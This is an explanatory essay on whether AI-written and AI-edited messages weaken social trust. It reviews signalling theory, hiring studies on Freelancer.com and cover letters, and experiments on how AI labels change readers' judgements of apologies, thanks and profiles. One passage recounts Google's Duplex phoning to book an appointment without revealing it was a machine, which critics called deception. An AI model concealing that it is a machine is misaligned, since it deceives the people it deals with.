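# Will AI-Mediated Communication Erode the Norms That Sustain Social Trust?

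## Social trust, social norms and AI-mediated communication

Social trust is the expectation that most people, including strangers, will not take advantage of you. A person buying a used bicycle from an online advert relies on it, as does an employer inviting an applicant to interview based on a letter. Social scientists also call it generalised trust, because it is trust in people in general rather than in a friend whose record you know.

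Trust in institutions, unlike social trust, is confidence that a court, a bank or a government will do its job. A person can think the courts are corrupt and the neighbours honest, or the reverse. Trust in AI differs from both because it is a judgement about whether a system's output is accurate enough to act on. Someone may rely on a chatbot every day and still think less of a colleague who uses one to write apologies. A poll in which people distrust AI is therefore weak evidence about whether they distrust each other.

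Strangers learn much of what they know about one another from writing, and AI systems now write, reword and summarise a good deal of it. Whether this damages social trust depends on norms people mostly follow without thinking, such as meaning what they write, and on what happens to those norms when people write with AI.

### Two ways to measure trust

The older measure of social trust is a survey question. For decades, interviewers in many countries have asked, in nearly the same words, whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful in dealing with people. The share who choose the first answer is the usual measure of a country's level of trust, and in the United States it has fallen over several decades. The question is inexpensive to ask and allows comparisons over long periods. But it is vague, because respondents decide for themselves who "most people" are and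 may choose the second answer out of caution rather than distrust.

The other measure is the trust game, which the economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995. Two anonymous strangers start with $10 each. If the sender gives the receiver $6, the experimenter triples it to $18. The receiver then has $28 and may return any part of the $18, or none of it. If the receiver returns $9, the sender finishes with $13 and the receiver with $19, so both have gained. If the receiver returns nothing, the sender is left with $4. A sender who expected the receiver to be purely self-interested would send nothing, and the pair would have $20 between them instead of the $40 they would have if the sender gave all $10.

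The amount sent measures trust, and the amount returned measures trustworthiness. Both measures are imperfect, since generous people and people who like taking risks also send more. But the game is useful for studying AI because an experimenter can change one thing, such as whether a chatbot wrote the partner's message, and see whether the amounts change too.

### What makes a rule a social norm

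The definition of a social norm most widely used among philosophers comes from Cristina Bicchieri, and Kelly and Davis set out its conditions in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*. Consider the rule that people write their own condolence letters. For this to be a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, people must expect others to write their own (an empirical expectation), believe that others think one ought to (a normative expectation), and prefer to follow the rule on condition that they have both expectations. Punishment often accompanies such norms, but the definition does not require it.

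The conditional preference separates norms from habits. People carry umbrellas in the rain whatever their neighbours do. But someone who writes condolence letters by hand only because everyone else does, and would think badly of a shortcut, may stop on learning that everyone else has stopped. For a norm to change, members of the group have to change their beliefs about each other, so lecturing them about the harm a practice does will rarely shift it.

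Kelly and Davis think this account is right about the cases it covers but too narrow as a theory of norms. On their view, a person who has fully acquired a norm follows it because it seems the right thing to do, and feels an urge to punish those who break it, sometimes even when punishing them leaves the punisher worse off. The disagreement matters for AI because, if honesty about authorship rests on conditional preferences, learning that everyone else uses a chatbot could be enough to end it. If people have internalised the norm, many will stay honest anyway. Which of these is true probably depends on the kind of writing, since it is hard to imagine people feeling much guilt over an automated note to a supplier.

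The economist Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Social Norms* (2015) defines a norm more loosely, as any pattern of behaviour that enforces itself within a group: everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and wants to conform given that expectation. Fear of disapproval can sustain a norm, but people also conform in order to coordinate, as when they use words in their usual meanings, or because a common benchmark saves them a decision. Some norms also work as signals. Punctuality and good manners matter little in themselves, but people take them as signs of reliability and think less of anyone who neglects them. Many conventions of letter-writing seem to be norms of this kind.

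Self-enforcing patterns of behavior can outlast the reasons for them. When the United States changed its pension law in the early 1960s so that retiring at 62 did not reduce expected benefits, many people kept retiring at 65, and the spike in retirements at that age lasted well into the 1990s. Young adds that norms of mutual trust, or the lack of it, can persist for centuries, and that norms tend to give way suddenly when they do change. Norms of honest communication may likewise survive long after AI has removed some of the reasons for them, so a lack of visible damage in the first few years is weak evidence that none is coming.

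### What counts as AI-mediated communication

The term dates from before ChatGPT. Hancock, Naaman and Levy, in *AI-Mediated Communication*, defined it in 2020 as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf, in order to achieve that person's goals. The definition takes in a great deal, including autocorrect. To sort the cases they proposed several dimensions:

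- how much the AI changes, from a spelling correction to a whole new message;
- the medium, whether text, audio or video;
- the goal, such as appearing trustworthy, attractive or funny;
- how far the AI acts without the sender's supervision;
- whose side it is on, since a tool can also work for the receiver, for instance by assessing whether the sender is lying.

They left out conversations with assistants such as Siri because these involve no second person. They also left out news feeds, spam filters and other ranking systems, reasoning that a category containing every algorithm between people would be too large to study.

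At the modest end of the range, Gmail suggests several short replies to an email, and the recipient picks one and may edit it. Further along, a chatbot writes a full draft, which senders increasingly send without reading. At the far end, an AI agent conducts the exchange alone. Google demonstrated an early version in 2018, when its Duplex assistant phoned to make an appointment, said "um" and "mm-hmm", and did not reveal that it was a machine. Critics called this deception. An AI system that takes this more active role between people, by negotiating, screening, summarising or mediating, is an AI intermediary.

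What people will accept varies along the same range. People don't expect to be told that a message was autocorrected. Hancock and colleagues speculated that people would tolerate strategically polished messages in business, where they already expect them, but object to them between romantic partners.

### How much writing now involves AI

Private messages aren't publicly archived for researchers to sample, so the evidence on everyday correspondence is mostly self-reported. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found that in April 2026, 54% of American adults said they never used AI to help them write, and 16% said they used it at least weekly. In a newer wave, reported in YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, the figures were 51% and 17%, compared with 60% and 12% the previous August. The change since April is within the margin of error, but the change over the whole period is harder to attribute to sampling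 error.

People who write with AI mostly use it to help with their own text. Among Americans who use AI to write, 45% had used it to reword sentences and 22% to produce whole documents or messages that they then edited. Only 14% had sent whole messages unedited, or about 6% of all adults. Disapproval is still common, and 52% of those YouGov asked would not consider having AI write an email to someone.

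Use at work looks similar. According to a Harvard summary of research on ChatGPT, writing made up 40% of work-related messages in mid-2025, and about two-thirds of those writing requests involved existing text. In Britain, where a third of workers use AI on the job, YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI* reports that 56% of those users have it edit or check their writing and 46% have it write letters or emails.

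*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) directly estimates AI use in public writing from the statistical traces that language models leave in text. It estimates that by late summer 2024 AI accounted for about 18% of the text in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, 24% in press releases on one corporate newswire and 14% in those of United Nations country teams. In job postings by small firms, the share was between 6% and 10% in 2023, and higher among the youngest firms. Growth had flattened in all of these by 2024, but Liang and colleagues could not tell whether adoption had peaked or the models had become harder to detect.

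The share of webpages containing AI-generated text is still growing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) samples more than five million pages and estimates that 24% of crawlable webpages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to the start of 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since. It ranges from about 12% on the most heavily linked sites to about 28% on the least linked, which belong mostly to small businesses, local organisations and private individuals. Strangers often have no way to judge these site owners other than by their websites.

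A month earlier, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) reported a much lower figure of 10% of English-language pages in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*. The gap is probably due to method, since Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages that one detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues combined detectors and corrected for false alarms and misses. Language does not explain it, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Both totals also include many old pages that no chatbot could have written. For pages published since ChatGPT appeared, Pew Research Center puts the figure at 35%, which is probably a better guide to how much AI text people encounter when they read new pages.

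### Cultural evolution and machine culture

Cultural evolution is change in a population's behaviours and beliefs as people copy, adapt and drop what they see others do. Like biological evolution, it needs variation (people do things differently), transmission (they learn from one another) and selection (some practices catch on and others fade). Norms change in the same way. Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn (2024) write in *Norm Dynamics* that norms that do better than their rivals tend to become more common. A norm that once served people well can become a poor fit when conditions change. This may be happening to the habit of reading fluent prose as a sign of effort.

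In *Machine culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues argued that intelligent machines now alter the variation, transmission and selection of culture. Generative models add new variants, chatbots pass on knowledge that people used to get from each other, and recommender systems influence which variants people see and adopt. Their best evidence comes from the board game Go. The quality of professional play had barely improved between 1950 and 2016, when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Play then improved sharply, partly because players copied the program and partly because they began to find new moves of their own.

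Unlike in Go, no score shows whether a change in manners is an improvement, and the evidence that AI is changing how people use language is more ambiguous. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes are about twice as frequent on recent webpages as in 2023, and that the frequency of a set of words chatbots favour has more than doubled. But those counts include AI-written pages, so they do not establish that people have picked up the habits. Hancock and colleagues had earlier noted that the first suggested replies were excessively cheerful, and that they could shift what everyone expects of a reply, including people who never use them. Machine culture so far offers a framework and a set of questions about norms of honesty and trust. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, still list the effect of AI on cooperation and norm formation among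 the problems that researchers need to model.

### Four supports of trust

AI-mediated communication could weaken, replace or strengthen at least four of the reasons strangers have to rely on each other.

A costly signal is an act that is believable because it is easier for someone who has the quality it shows than for someone who lacks it. A good cover letter takes an able writer an hour and a weak writer a weekend, so an employer learns something about the applicant from it. If a chatbot can produce one for either applicant in a minute, the employer learns much less and may turn to live tests instead. But if the job requires no writing, the letter was partly testing an irrelevant skill, and a tool that helps a skilled welder describe her work could make applications more informative. Some people do seem to use AI to help them put their case in writing. Liang and colleagues found slightly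 more AI text in consumer complaints from areas with fewer graduates (19.9%, compared with 17.4% in areas with more), although data on areas cannot show who wrote which complaint.

Recipients also assume sincere human authorship: that a person wrote the message and meant it. Senders seldom mention AI help, so recipients presumably still assume there was none. Once they stop assuming this, an expression of gratitude may lose the part of its value that came from the sender's effort. Readers might instead come to assume that whoever sends a message stands behind it, much as they do with a printed greeting card. AI may also help people writing in a second language say what they mean more accurately.

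Reputation lets people deal safely with those they have never met. Biologists and economists call the underlying pattern indirect reciprocity, meaning that people help those known to have helped others. It works only while reports of past conduct are roughly true and reach the people who need them. AI can easily fabricate such reports, but it can also gather and check more reports than any person could. In the simple mathematical models that Han and colleagues review, artificial agents that steer cooperation towards people of good reputation can trigger large-scale cooperation. However, those agents follow fixed rules and differ greatly from a language model retelling what somebody did.

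Blame is the last of the four. People keep their word partly because others will hold them responsible if they do not, and an AI intermediary makes it less obvious whom to hold responsible. In an early experiment that Hancock and colleagues describe, Hohenstein and Jung found that when a conversation about a task went badly, participants assigned their partners less responsibility if an AI system had been suggesting replies. This might protect a working relationship after an honest misunderstanding, or give a careless partner an excuse. But people do not always shift blame to the tool. Readers still held writers responsible for spelling mistakes long after spellcheckers became common. An AI system that records who gave it which instructions could even make responsibility easier to trace than in ordinary conversation.

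## Written applications as evidence of ability

Hiring is the best-measured case of AI weakening a signal whose value depends on the effort behind it. Employers have long treated written applications as evidence of ability, and hiring websites record what each applicant wrote, how long it took and who got the job.

### Spence's model of signalling

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence argued that employers might pay graduates more even if college had taught them nothing useful, because able people find studying easier. They can therefore study to a level that others would not find worth matching, so employers who take a degree as a sign of ability will turn out to be right.

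The same reasoning applies to cover letters. Suppose that employers cannot observe ability directly, and that being thought able is worth 10 units of time and effort to any applicant. A tailored paragraph, say about the employer's own project, takes an able applicant 4 units and a less able one 12. If half a paragraph were enough to impress employers, less able applicants would put in 6 units to gain 10. Everyone would then write half a paragraph, and employers could not use the letters to tell applicants apart. To deter the less able, employers have to expect at least 10/12 of a paragraph, or about 0.83, which would take those applicants the full 10 units. Able applicants can write that much with 3.3 units, for a net gain of 6.7, while the less able write nothing. Employers who believe that tailored letters come from able people are then correct, so nobody has a reason to behave differently.

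An application letter can be evidence of ability even if the employer has no use for the letter itself, as long as writing it is easier for strong applicants than for weak ones. The economist Bo Cowgill discussed this with Benzell and Fradkin in a podcast interview, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, using the example of a tribe that admits only people who have killed a lion. The test works because killing a lion is easier for the strong, and it stops working once everyone has a gun.

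AI lowers the cost of writing for both groups, and what follows depends on how much it lowers each:

| Cost per unit to the able | Cost per unit to the less able | Units needed to stand out | Total cost to the able |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 0.83 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10, so nothing gained |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

When AI lowers the cost of each unit of writing to 1 for everyone, the less able can match anything the able write at the same cost, and writing no longer separates them. If a unit costs the able 1 and the less able 2, writing still separates them, but the able have to write 5 units. Their total cost is then 5, which is 50% more than before AI, although each unit costs them a quarter of what it did. If AI helps the able most, so that the costs are 1 and 6, they stand out at a lower total cost than before. The total cost to the able depends only on the ratio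 between the two unit costs, so lower writing costs alone do not determine whether letters remain informative.

### Proposals on Freelancer.com before and after ChatGPT

On Freelancer.com, clients post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Anaïs Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that clients receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. Any information beyond the price is therefore valuable. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted on the site between January 2021 and July 2024.

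To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model grade about 1.6 million of the proposals against the job posts they answered. It gave each proposal 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine criteria. Five concerned the particular job, such as whether the worker had clearly read the post and understood how hard the task was. The other four concerned general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific points counted double, and a proposal lost all of them if it was more than 96% identical to another by the same worker. In a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

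Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the submission of the proposal. Before ChatGPT, this averaged less than a minute and a half. The signal therefore depended on very little work, and a tool that saved a worker two minutes was enough to disrupt it.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal with a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being chosen as much as cutting the price by about $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Clients cared much more about tailoring than polish. The equivalent price cut was about $27 for the job-specific marks alone and under $7 for the general ones. The timing data also fit Spence's account. Workers scored higher on the proposals they spent longer writing, and among workers who got the job, those who had spent longer were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating.

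By mid-2024 the $26 had fallen to about $15, and the score no longer predicted whether a worker would earn five stars. In April 2023 the site had launched its own AI tool that wrote a proposal in one click. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points out of 18, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and those that workers spent longer on scored slightly lower. Time spent on a proposal still predicted good work almost as well as before, but clients could not see that time and could no longer estimate it from the proposal.

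Proposal scores varied more than they had before AI, so clients could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could learn less about the worker from the difference.

A comparison of two periods cannot rule out other causes. The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and more of them came from newcomers. But the timing points to AI, because the advantage of a high score began to shrink after ChatGPT's release and shrank further when the site launched its tool.

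### The simulated market without signals

None of this shows that clients hired worse workers. To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert fitted a version of Spence's model to the data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market with uninformative proposals and everything else unchanged. The simulated clients had to choose by price and by visible traits such as ratings and country. They hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

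These figures come from simulating an extreme case in which proposals carry no information at all, though news reports could easily present them as something that has happened. In 2024, a better proposal was still worth $15 to a real worker. The simulation also gives clients no new way of vetting workers. Because the model infers workers' ability from the effort they chose, it partly assumes that Spence's account is right. The figures are probably closer to an upper limit on the harm from this one cause than to a forecast.

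The simulation is more useful for showing who would lose. Visible traits accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability, so they were a poor substitute for proposals. Able workers also tended to have higher costs, which put them at a disadvantage once clients chose mainly on price. Hiring of workers who were both very able and very expensive fell by 24%. The share of jobs filled hardly changed, and clients as a group lost almost nothing because they paid lower wages for the less able workers they hired.

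### What employers used instead

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the launch of the same site's AI tool. They followed about 5.5 million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs between January and September 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the researchers could compare them with workers who lacked access. Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by how much a letter's vocabulary overlapped with the job post's, giving more weight to rarer words.

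Using the tool increased tailoring by 1.36 standard deviations. It also seems to have raised the chance of a callback (a private message from the client) by 3.6 percentage points from a base of 7%. That estimate is imprecise, and the benefit faded after two months, as it would if clients were learning to discount the letters. Across the whole market, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%, and the link between tailoring and job offers by 79%.

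Clients relied more on work histories after the launch. The site gives each worker a score based on past reviews and lists applicants in that order. A worker's place in the order became about 5% more predictive of a callback, but no more predictive of an offer. The 5% increase is larger than it looks because the ranking was already by far the stronger predictor. The change hurts newcomers, who have no reviews and now gain less from writing a good letter.

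The share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project did not change. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation too, the number of hires stayed nearly constant, but the people hired changed. Stable totals therefore don't show whether the right people are getting the work. Cui and colleagues add that freelance clients can also rely on reviews, while people judging first-time job-seekers or college applicants may have much less other evidence.

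Clients may still see some of the effort that workers put into an application. Workers sent more than three-quarters of the AI drafts within a minute of requesting them. Among drafts by the same worker, an extra three and a half minutes of editing was associated with a chance of an offer that was 0.3 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.6%. However, workers may spend longer on applications for jobs that suit them, and Cui and colleagues do not claim that the editing caused the offers.

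### Cover letters for graduate jobs

Freelance proposals are short, hurried and usually for one-off work. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026) tested longer letters for permanent jobs. In spring 2024, they had 137 students at two Dutch universities each write a letter for an entry-level position at one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. Only a randomly chosen group of students could use ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the company graded each letter without knowing about the experiment.

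Letters that students wrote with ChatGPT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, a difference barely distinguishable from chance in such a small sample. The weakest letters improved most, which narrowed the gap between applicants. Spence's model predicts trouble in such cases. But recruiters were no more inclined to interview the students who had used ChatGPT. The letters improved mainly in their openings and closings, whereas interview decisions depended most on clarity and on the section about motivation. ChatGPT cut grammatical errors by more than a third but introduced longer words, and recruiters found the letters no clearer overall.

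The students had ChatGPT 3.5, which is now several generations old. Newer models may well write a convincing paragraph about why someone wants to work at Philips, which would make the part of the letter recruiters still relied on vulnerable too.

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters judged a selection of the letters. They did no better than chance at telling which writers had used ChatGPT. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues told them who had, the recruiters' average ratings did not change, but they rated strong letters written without AI higher and were more willing to interview the writers. Recruiters evidently still value unaided writing when they can be sure of it, but they usually can't, so a good writer who works without AI gets no credit for it. Using a model of the labour market based on their results, Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimated an efficiency loss of at most 0.8%.

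### When AI makes skill easier to see

In these studies AI mostly helped weaker writers catch up, but it could instead help stronger writers more. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) treats the quality of a pitch as the sum of the writer's effort, the writer's expertise, the boost from AI, and chance. The reader sees only the total and has to infer the writer's expertise from it. How well that works depends on the covariance between expertise and boost, which is positive if experts gain more from AI and negative if novices do.

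Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose everyone makes the same effort, and that expertise and chance each have a variance of 1. Without AI, the quality of a pitch accounts for 50% of the variation in expertise. Now add an AI boost with a variance of 0.25:

- If the boost is unrelated to expertise, the figure falls to 44%, because readers have one more unknown to contend with.
- If novices gain more, with a covariance of −0.25, it falls to 32%.
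- If the boost rises exactly in step with expertise, a covariance of 0.5, it climbs to 69%.

In the last case an employer should want every applicant to use AI.

Experts might gain more from AI when getting good results from it takes knowledge. Cowgill and colleagues mention an informal demonstration with an image generator, in which a trained artist's pictures improved far more than a beginner's because the artist knew what to ask for. Cowgill also suggested to Benzell and Fradkin that good candidates already score near the maximum on many tests, so AI can do little except raise the scores of the others. A harder or more open-ended task would give experts more room to improve.

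The paper also reports experiments from 2023. Cowgill and colleagues recruited 343 people to write job applications or pitches for start-ups, and 801 people with experience of hiring or investing to judge them. Because each writer pitched in one field they had worked in and one they hadn't, the researchers knew which pitches came from experts and could count the judges' mistakes. Writers worked first unaided and then with ChatGPT. ChatGPT increased the judges' mistakes by 4% to 9% and made them 6% to 9% more interested in costlier evidence, such as a background check.

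For writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, judges identified experts more accurately when the writers had used ChatGPT. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that someone who has spent a career in education knows the field's English terms and can use them to steer the chatbot, while an outsider with weak English cannot. This is some of the better evidence that AI can help people writing in a second language show what they know.

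The 4% to 9% increase in errors can't be compared directly with the 51% fall on Freelancer.com, because the first figure measures the accuracy of judgements and the second measures the weight clients give to a letter. The judges also knew which writers had used ChatGPT, while clients on Freelancer.com did not, so the experiment may understate the confusion in an ordinary market.

### Paying more to show the same ability

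Even if letters still reveal ability, able applicants may have to spend more to show it, as they do in the example when costs fall to 1 and 2. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) extends Spence's model to include the companies that sell the AI. Applicants choose whether to pay for it, and employers cannot see who has. Applicants can also offer evidence that AI cannot easily produce, such as a supervised work trial.

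The seller has an incentive to make AI more useful to the less able, even though they don't buy it. Suppose the able use AI for all 5 units they write, and the seller improves its product so that a unit would cost the less able 1.5 instead of 2. The able must now write 6.7 units to deter the less able from imitating them. They buy a third more AI, while the less able still write nothing. Vaccari shows that such improvements can be profitable and still leave society worse off than the old product would have, even though employers can identify the able in both cases.

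When several companies sell the same AI, competition pushes its price down to cost and letters fully reveal applicants' ability. But if the technology is expensive to develop, one company may end up as the only seller, and it may earn the most by selling to less able applicants so that everyone sends the same letter. These results are theoretical, and Vaccari assumes that ability is fixed and that the letter has no value of its own, which leaves out any benefit from clearer writing.

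Still, the model accounts for what applicants spend on letters, which studies of accuracy miss. If half the applicants in the example are able, an employer who ignored letters would value everyone at 5. Able applicants are left with the same amount after spending 5 on letters, so they gain nothing even from a signal that works perfectly. The Freelancer.com data may reflect similarly wasteful competition. In 2024 the average proposal took about a quarter less time than before ChatGPT, but each job attracted more than twice as many proposals, so workers together probably spent more time competing for each job.

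### From employers to strangers in general

An employer who no longer sees a polished application as evidence of ability may still trust the applicant to work honestly. None of these studies measured whether employers came to think worse of applicants as people.

Job applicants also have an unusually strong reason to oversell themselves. Galdin and Silbert distinguish writing meant to persuade from writing meant to inform, which they expect AI to improve. A tenant who reports a leak wants the landlord to understand the problem, and a chatbot that makes the report clearer helps both. Apologies and thank-you notes are a third kind of writing, because they are evidence of regard more than of skill.

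Employers are also well placed to adapt. Clients on Freelancer.com have money at stake and find out whether the job gets done, and they began to give less weight to tailored proposals within months of ChatGPT's release. Someone who wonders whether a new neighbour's friendly note was sincere has no review score to check and may never find out. People could therefore take much longer to change how they interpret messages outside work, and they could reach the wrong conclusion.

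Readers who cannot tell who used AI become more sceptical of everyone, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to other kinds of messages. Of the letters that Cui and colleagues studied from after the launch of the site's tool, the tool wrote only about one in six, although an unknown number of other workers used ChatGPT. Clients still gave less weight to tailoring in all letters, so workers who wrote each proposal without AI benefited less from tailoring it. If people read other messages the same way, those who never use AI will also find it harder to convince strangers.

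## What readers infer about the sender of a message

Employers read a cover letter to learn what the applicant can do, while people read an apology, a thank-you note or a friendly profile partly to learn what the writer is like, and above all whether the writer cares about them. Strangers can't observe that directly, so they infer it from the words and from what they suppose went into writing them.

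### Why an apology is evidence of care

Suppose a neighbour has backed into your fence, and you think it equally likely that they are sorry and that they don't care. Eight in ten neighbours who are sorry would write you a considered letter, but only two in ten of the others would, because spending an hour on a letter seems worthwhile mainly to people who care what you think. If a letter arrives, the chance that this neighbour is sorry rises from 50% to 80%. If everyone has a chatbot to help them write, nine in ten of the sorry neighbours send a letter, but so do six in ten of the others, and the same letter raises the chance only to 60%.

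This is Spence's signaling argument applied to care instead of ability. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) say that such a signal is credible when it is hard to fake, the recipient can verify it, and it requires the sender to give something up. A handwritten apology meets these conditions better than a text message does, and generative AI weakens all three for anything typed.

A neighbour who admits fault for a damaged fence may still have to pay for it, even if AI wrote the apology. On this reasoning, an AI-written apology should keep more of its value than an AI-written thank-you note, which seldom commits the sender to anything.

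### Truth-default theory

Readers rarely work through probabilities like these. According to truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014, people normally believe what others tell them without considering whether it might be false. They start to doubt only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself or the known facts, or a warning from someone else. If the doubt proves unfounded, they go back to believing.

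Believing messages by default works well as long as most people are honest. In experiments, people can tell lies from truths only about 54% of the time. If 50 of every 1,000 messages are dishonest, believing all of them makes you right 950 times, while judging each one at 54% accuracy makes you right 540 times. If believing a lie and doubting a truth are equally bad, judging is better only when more than about 46% of messages are dishonest.

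Levine's theory concerns lies, and using AI isn't necessarily lying. Someone who sends an AI-written thank-you note may be as grateful as the note implies. But readers also seem to assume, without thinking about it, that the sender chose the words and put some effort into choosing them. AI text gives readers few of the prompts for suspicion that Levine lists, since it is fluent and consistent and has no demeanor that could seem dishonest. If the theory extends to authorship, readers should not suspect AI until something reminds them of it, and a reminder could then change how they read many messages at once.

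### The replicant effect

The earliest experiments on this predate ChatGPT by more than three years. In *How the Perception that Profile Text was Written by AI Affects Trustworthiness*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) had Americans read ten short Airbnb profiles and rate each host's trustworthiness out of 100. Real hosts had written every profile, but the researchers told some participants that an AI system had written all ten. The average rating from these participants was 66.6, the same as from participants who believed that the hosts had written all ten.

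The results changed when the researchers told participants that AI had written some of the profiles, without saying which. Participants then trusted a host less the more they suspected that AI had written the host's profile. In one group, hosts whose profiles seemed "definitely human-written" had an average trust score of 78, and those whose profiles seemed "definitely AI-generated" averaged 62. The researchers named this the replicant effect, after the androids that pass for people in the film *Blade Runner*.

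Participants who disliked a profile for other reasons may have guessed that AI wrote it, so those ratings alone can't show that suspicion lowered trust. For a third experiment, with 208 participants, the researchers chose profiles that other people had judged to sound like AI or like a person. Participants who had heard nothing about AI trusted the AI-sounding hosts slightly more than the others, by 71.1 to 69.3. When the researchers mentioned AI, this reversed, and the AI-sounding hosts lost 3 to 5 points relative to the others. The loss was largest when participants had to guess the origin of each profile before rating the host.

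However, the average rating across all the profiles barely changed. It was 70.2 among participants who had heard nothing about AI, 70.9 among those who knew the profiles were a mixture, and 70.0 among those who saw labels. Only the group that had to guess first gave lower ratings, averaging 67.8. Mentioning AI therefore mostly shifted trust from some hosts to others. The hosts who lost trust had all written their own profiles. Participants took a chatty style and personal details as signs of a human, and lists of facts as signs of a machine, so they trusted hosts who happened to write in lists less.

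Suspicion was also associated with a larger drop in ratings for good profiles than for bad ones. In the second experiment, each step up a six-point scale of suspicion went with a rating 2.5 points lower for profiles that earlier readers had found very trustworthy, but less than 1 point lower for those they had found untrustworthy.

### AI labels on kind and unkind messages

Readers might think less of a sender who uses AI because they dislike AI use in general, or because they can infer less about the sender from the message. Either would make an apology labelled as written with AI less effective. But if the message is unpleasant, dislike of AI use should make it look even worse, whereas being able to infer less about the sender should soften the bad impression it leaves.

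Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested this with a story about a neighbourhood event. After the event fails, a friend, John, texts the participant either to apologise or to blame them. GPT-4 wrote both messages, and half the participants saw a label saying that AI had helped with parts of the text.

The 119 participants rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to write as John did, and then how likely a cold person would be. A message's score is the first rating divided by the sum of the two. The score is 0.75 if warm people seem three times as likely as cold people to write the message, and 0.5 if both seem equally likely, in which case the message doesn't help tell them apart. The apology averaged 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it, so the label removed its value as evidence of warmth. The blaming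 message's score moved from 0.39 to 0.50, but a change of that size could be chance in a sample this small.

In a second experiment, 280 people rated John's warmth from 1 to 7. This time the event succeeded in some versions, and John either thanked the participant or took the credit.

| John's message | Warmth without a label | Warmth with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
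| Bragging | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The drops for thanks and apologies are far too large to be chance, but the rises for bragging and blame could be. The safe conclusion for those two is that the label did not make John look colder. This is evidence that a general dislike of AI use does not explain the lost warmth of the apology. A dislike that strong would also have lowered ratings of 4.08, which had plenty of room to fall.

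The label also made readers judge different behaviour more similarly. Without it, they rated John 1.75 points higher for apologising than for blaming. With it, the difference was 0.53. The difference between thanking and bragging shrank from 1.51 to 0.45. Both differences fell by about 70%, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to tell a considerate friend from a self-serving one.

Participants were fairly charitable about John's reasons for using AI. Of the 145 reasons they suggested, 73 were that he needed help finding the words, 30 that the subject was sensitive, 22 that he was short of time, 11 that he was lazy and 9 that he had little regard for the recipient. But they thought him less competent whatever the message. Using AI harmed the apology at least as much as the thanks, and if anything reduced its warmth more, so the sacrifice involved in admitting fault does not seem to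 have lessened the harm. Readers may care more about the effort of finding the words, or they may give John little credit for admitting something they already knew.

*U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* (Dunn, 2026) reports newer University of Michigan research in which people were more likely to question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages than of negative ones. Truth-default theory offers one explanation, since a motive to deceive is among the things that prompt doubt. Faking warmth can win someone forgiveness or a favour, but few people have much to gain from faking an insult.

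### How much help is too much

John's label left it unclear how much of the message was his, and the amount seems to matter. Lee's Korean review of research on AI-written apologies, *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까* (2026), describes three 2023 experiments by Glikson and Asscher about conflicts in multilingual workplaces. Participants found an apology less authentic if the writer had used AI, and were less willing to forgive. But there was no clear penalty if the writer had used AI only for what Zhu and Molnar describe as translation or correcting grammar, which should reassure people writing in a second language.

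Studies disagree about whether light use is safe. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found a penalty for AI-assisted messages as well as for those written entirely by AI. Their 547 participants also said that disclosing AI use was important, yet rated writers who disclosed it lower. Where the penalty begins matters because people mostly use AI to help with their own text, while experimenters usually test messages written entirely by AI.

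Readers can trust a sender less for using AI without thinking the message is worse. PsyPost's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* describes research on workplace emails in which 93% of participants accepted that a supervisor was the author of a lightly assisted message, but only 25% did when AI had done much more of the work and they had not seen the supervisor's prompt. Participants trusted the supervisor less when AI had done more, yet sometimes rated the heavily assisted emails as slightly more effective. The loss of trust matters little for a notice about a change of meeting room but more for praise, because an employee mostly wants to know whether the manager noticed the work.

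### When nobody mentions AI

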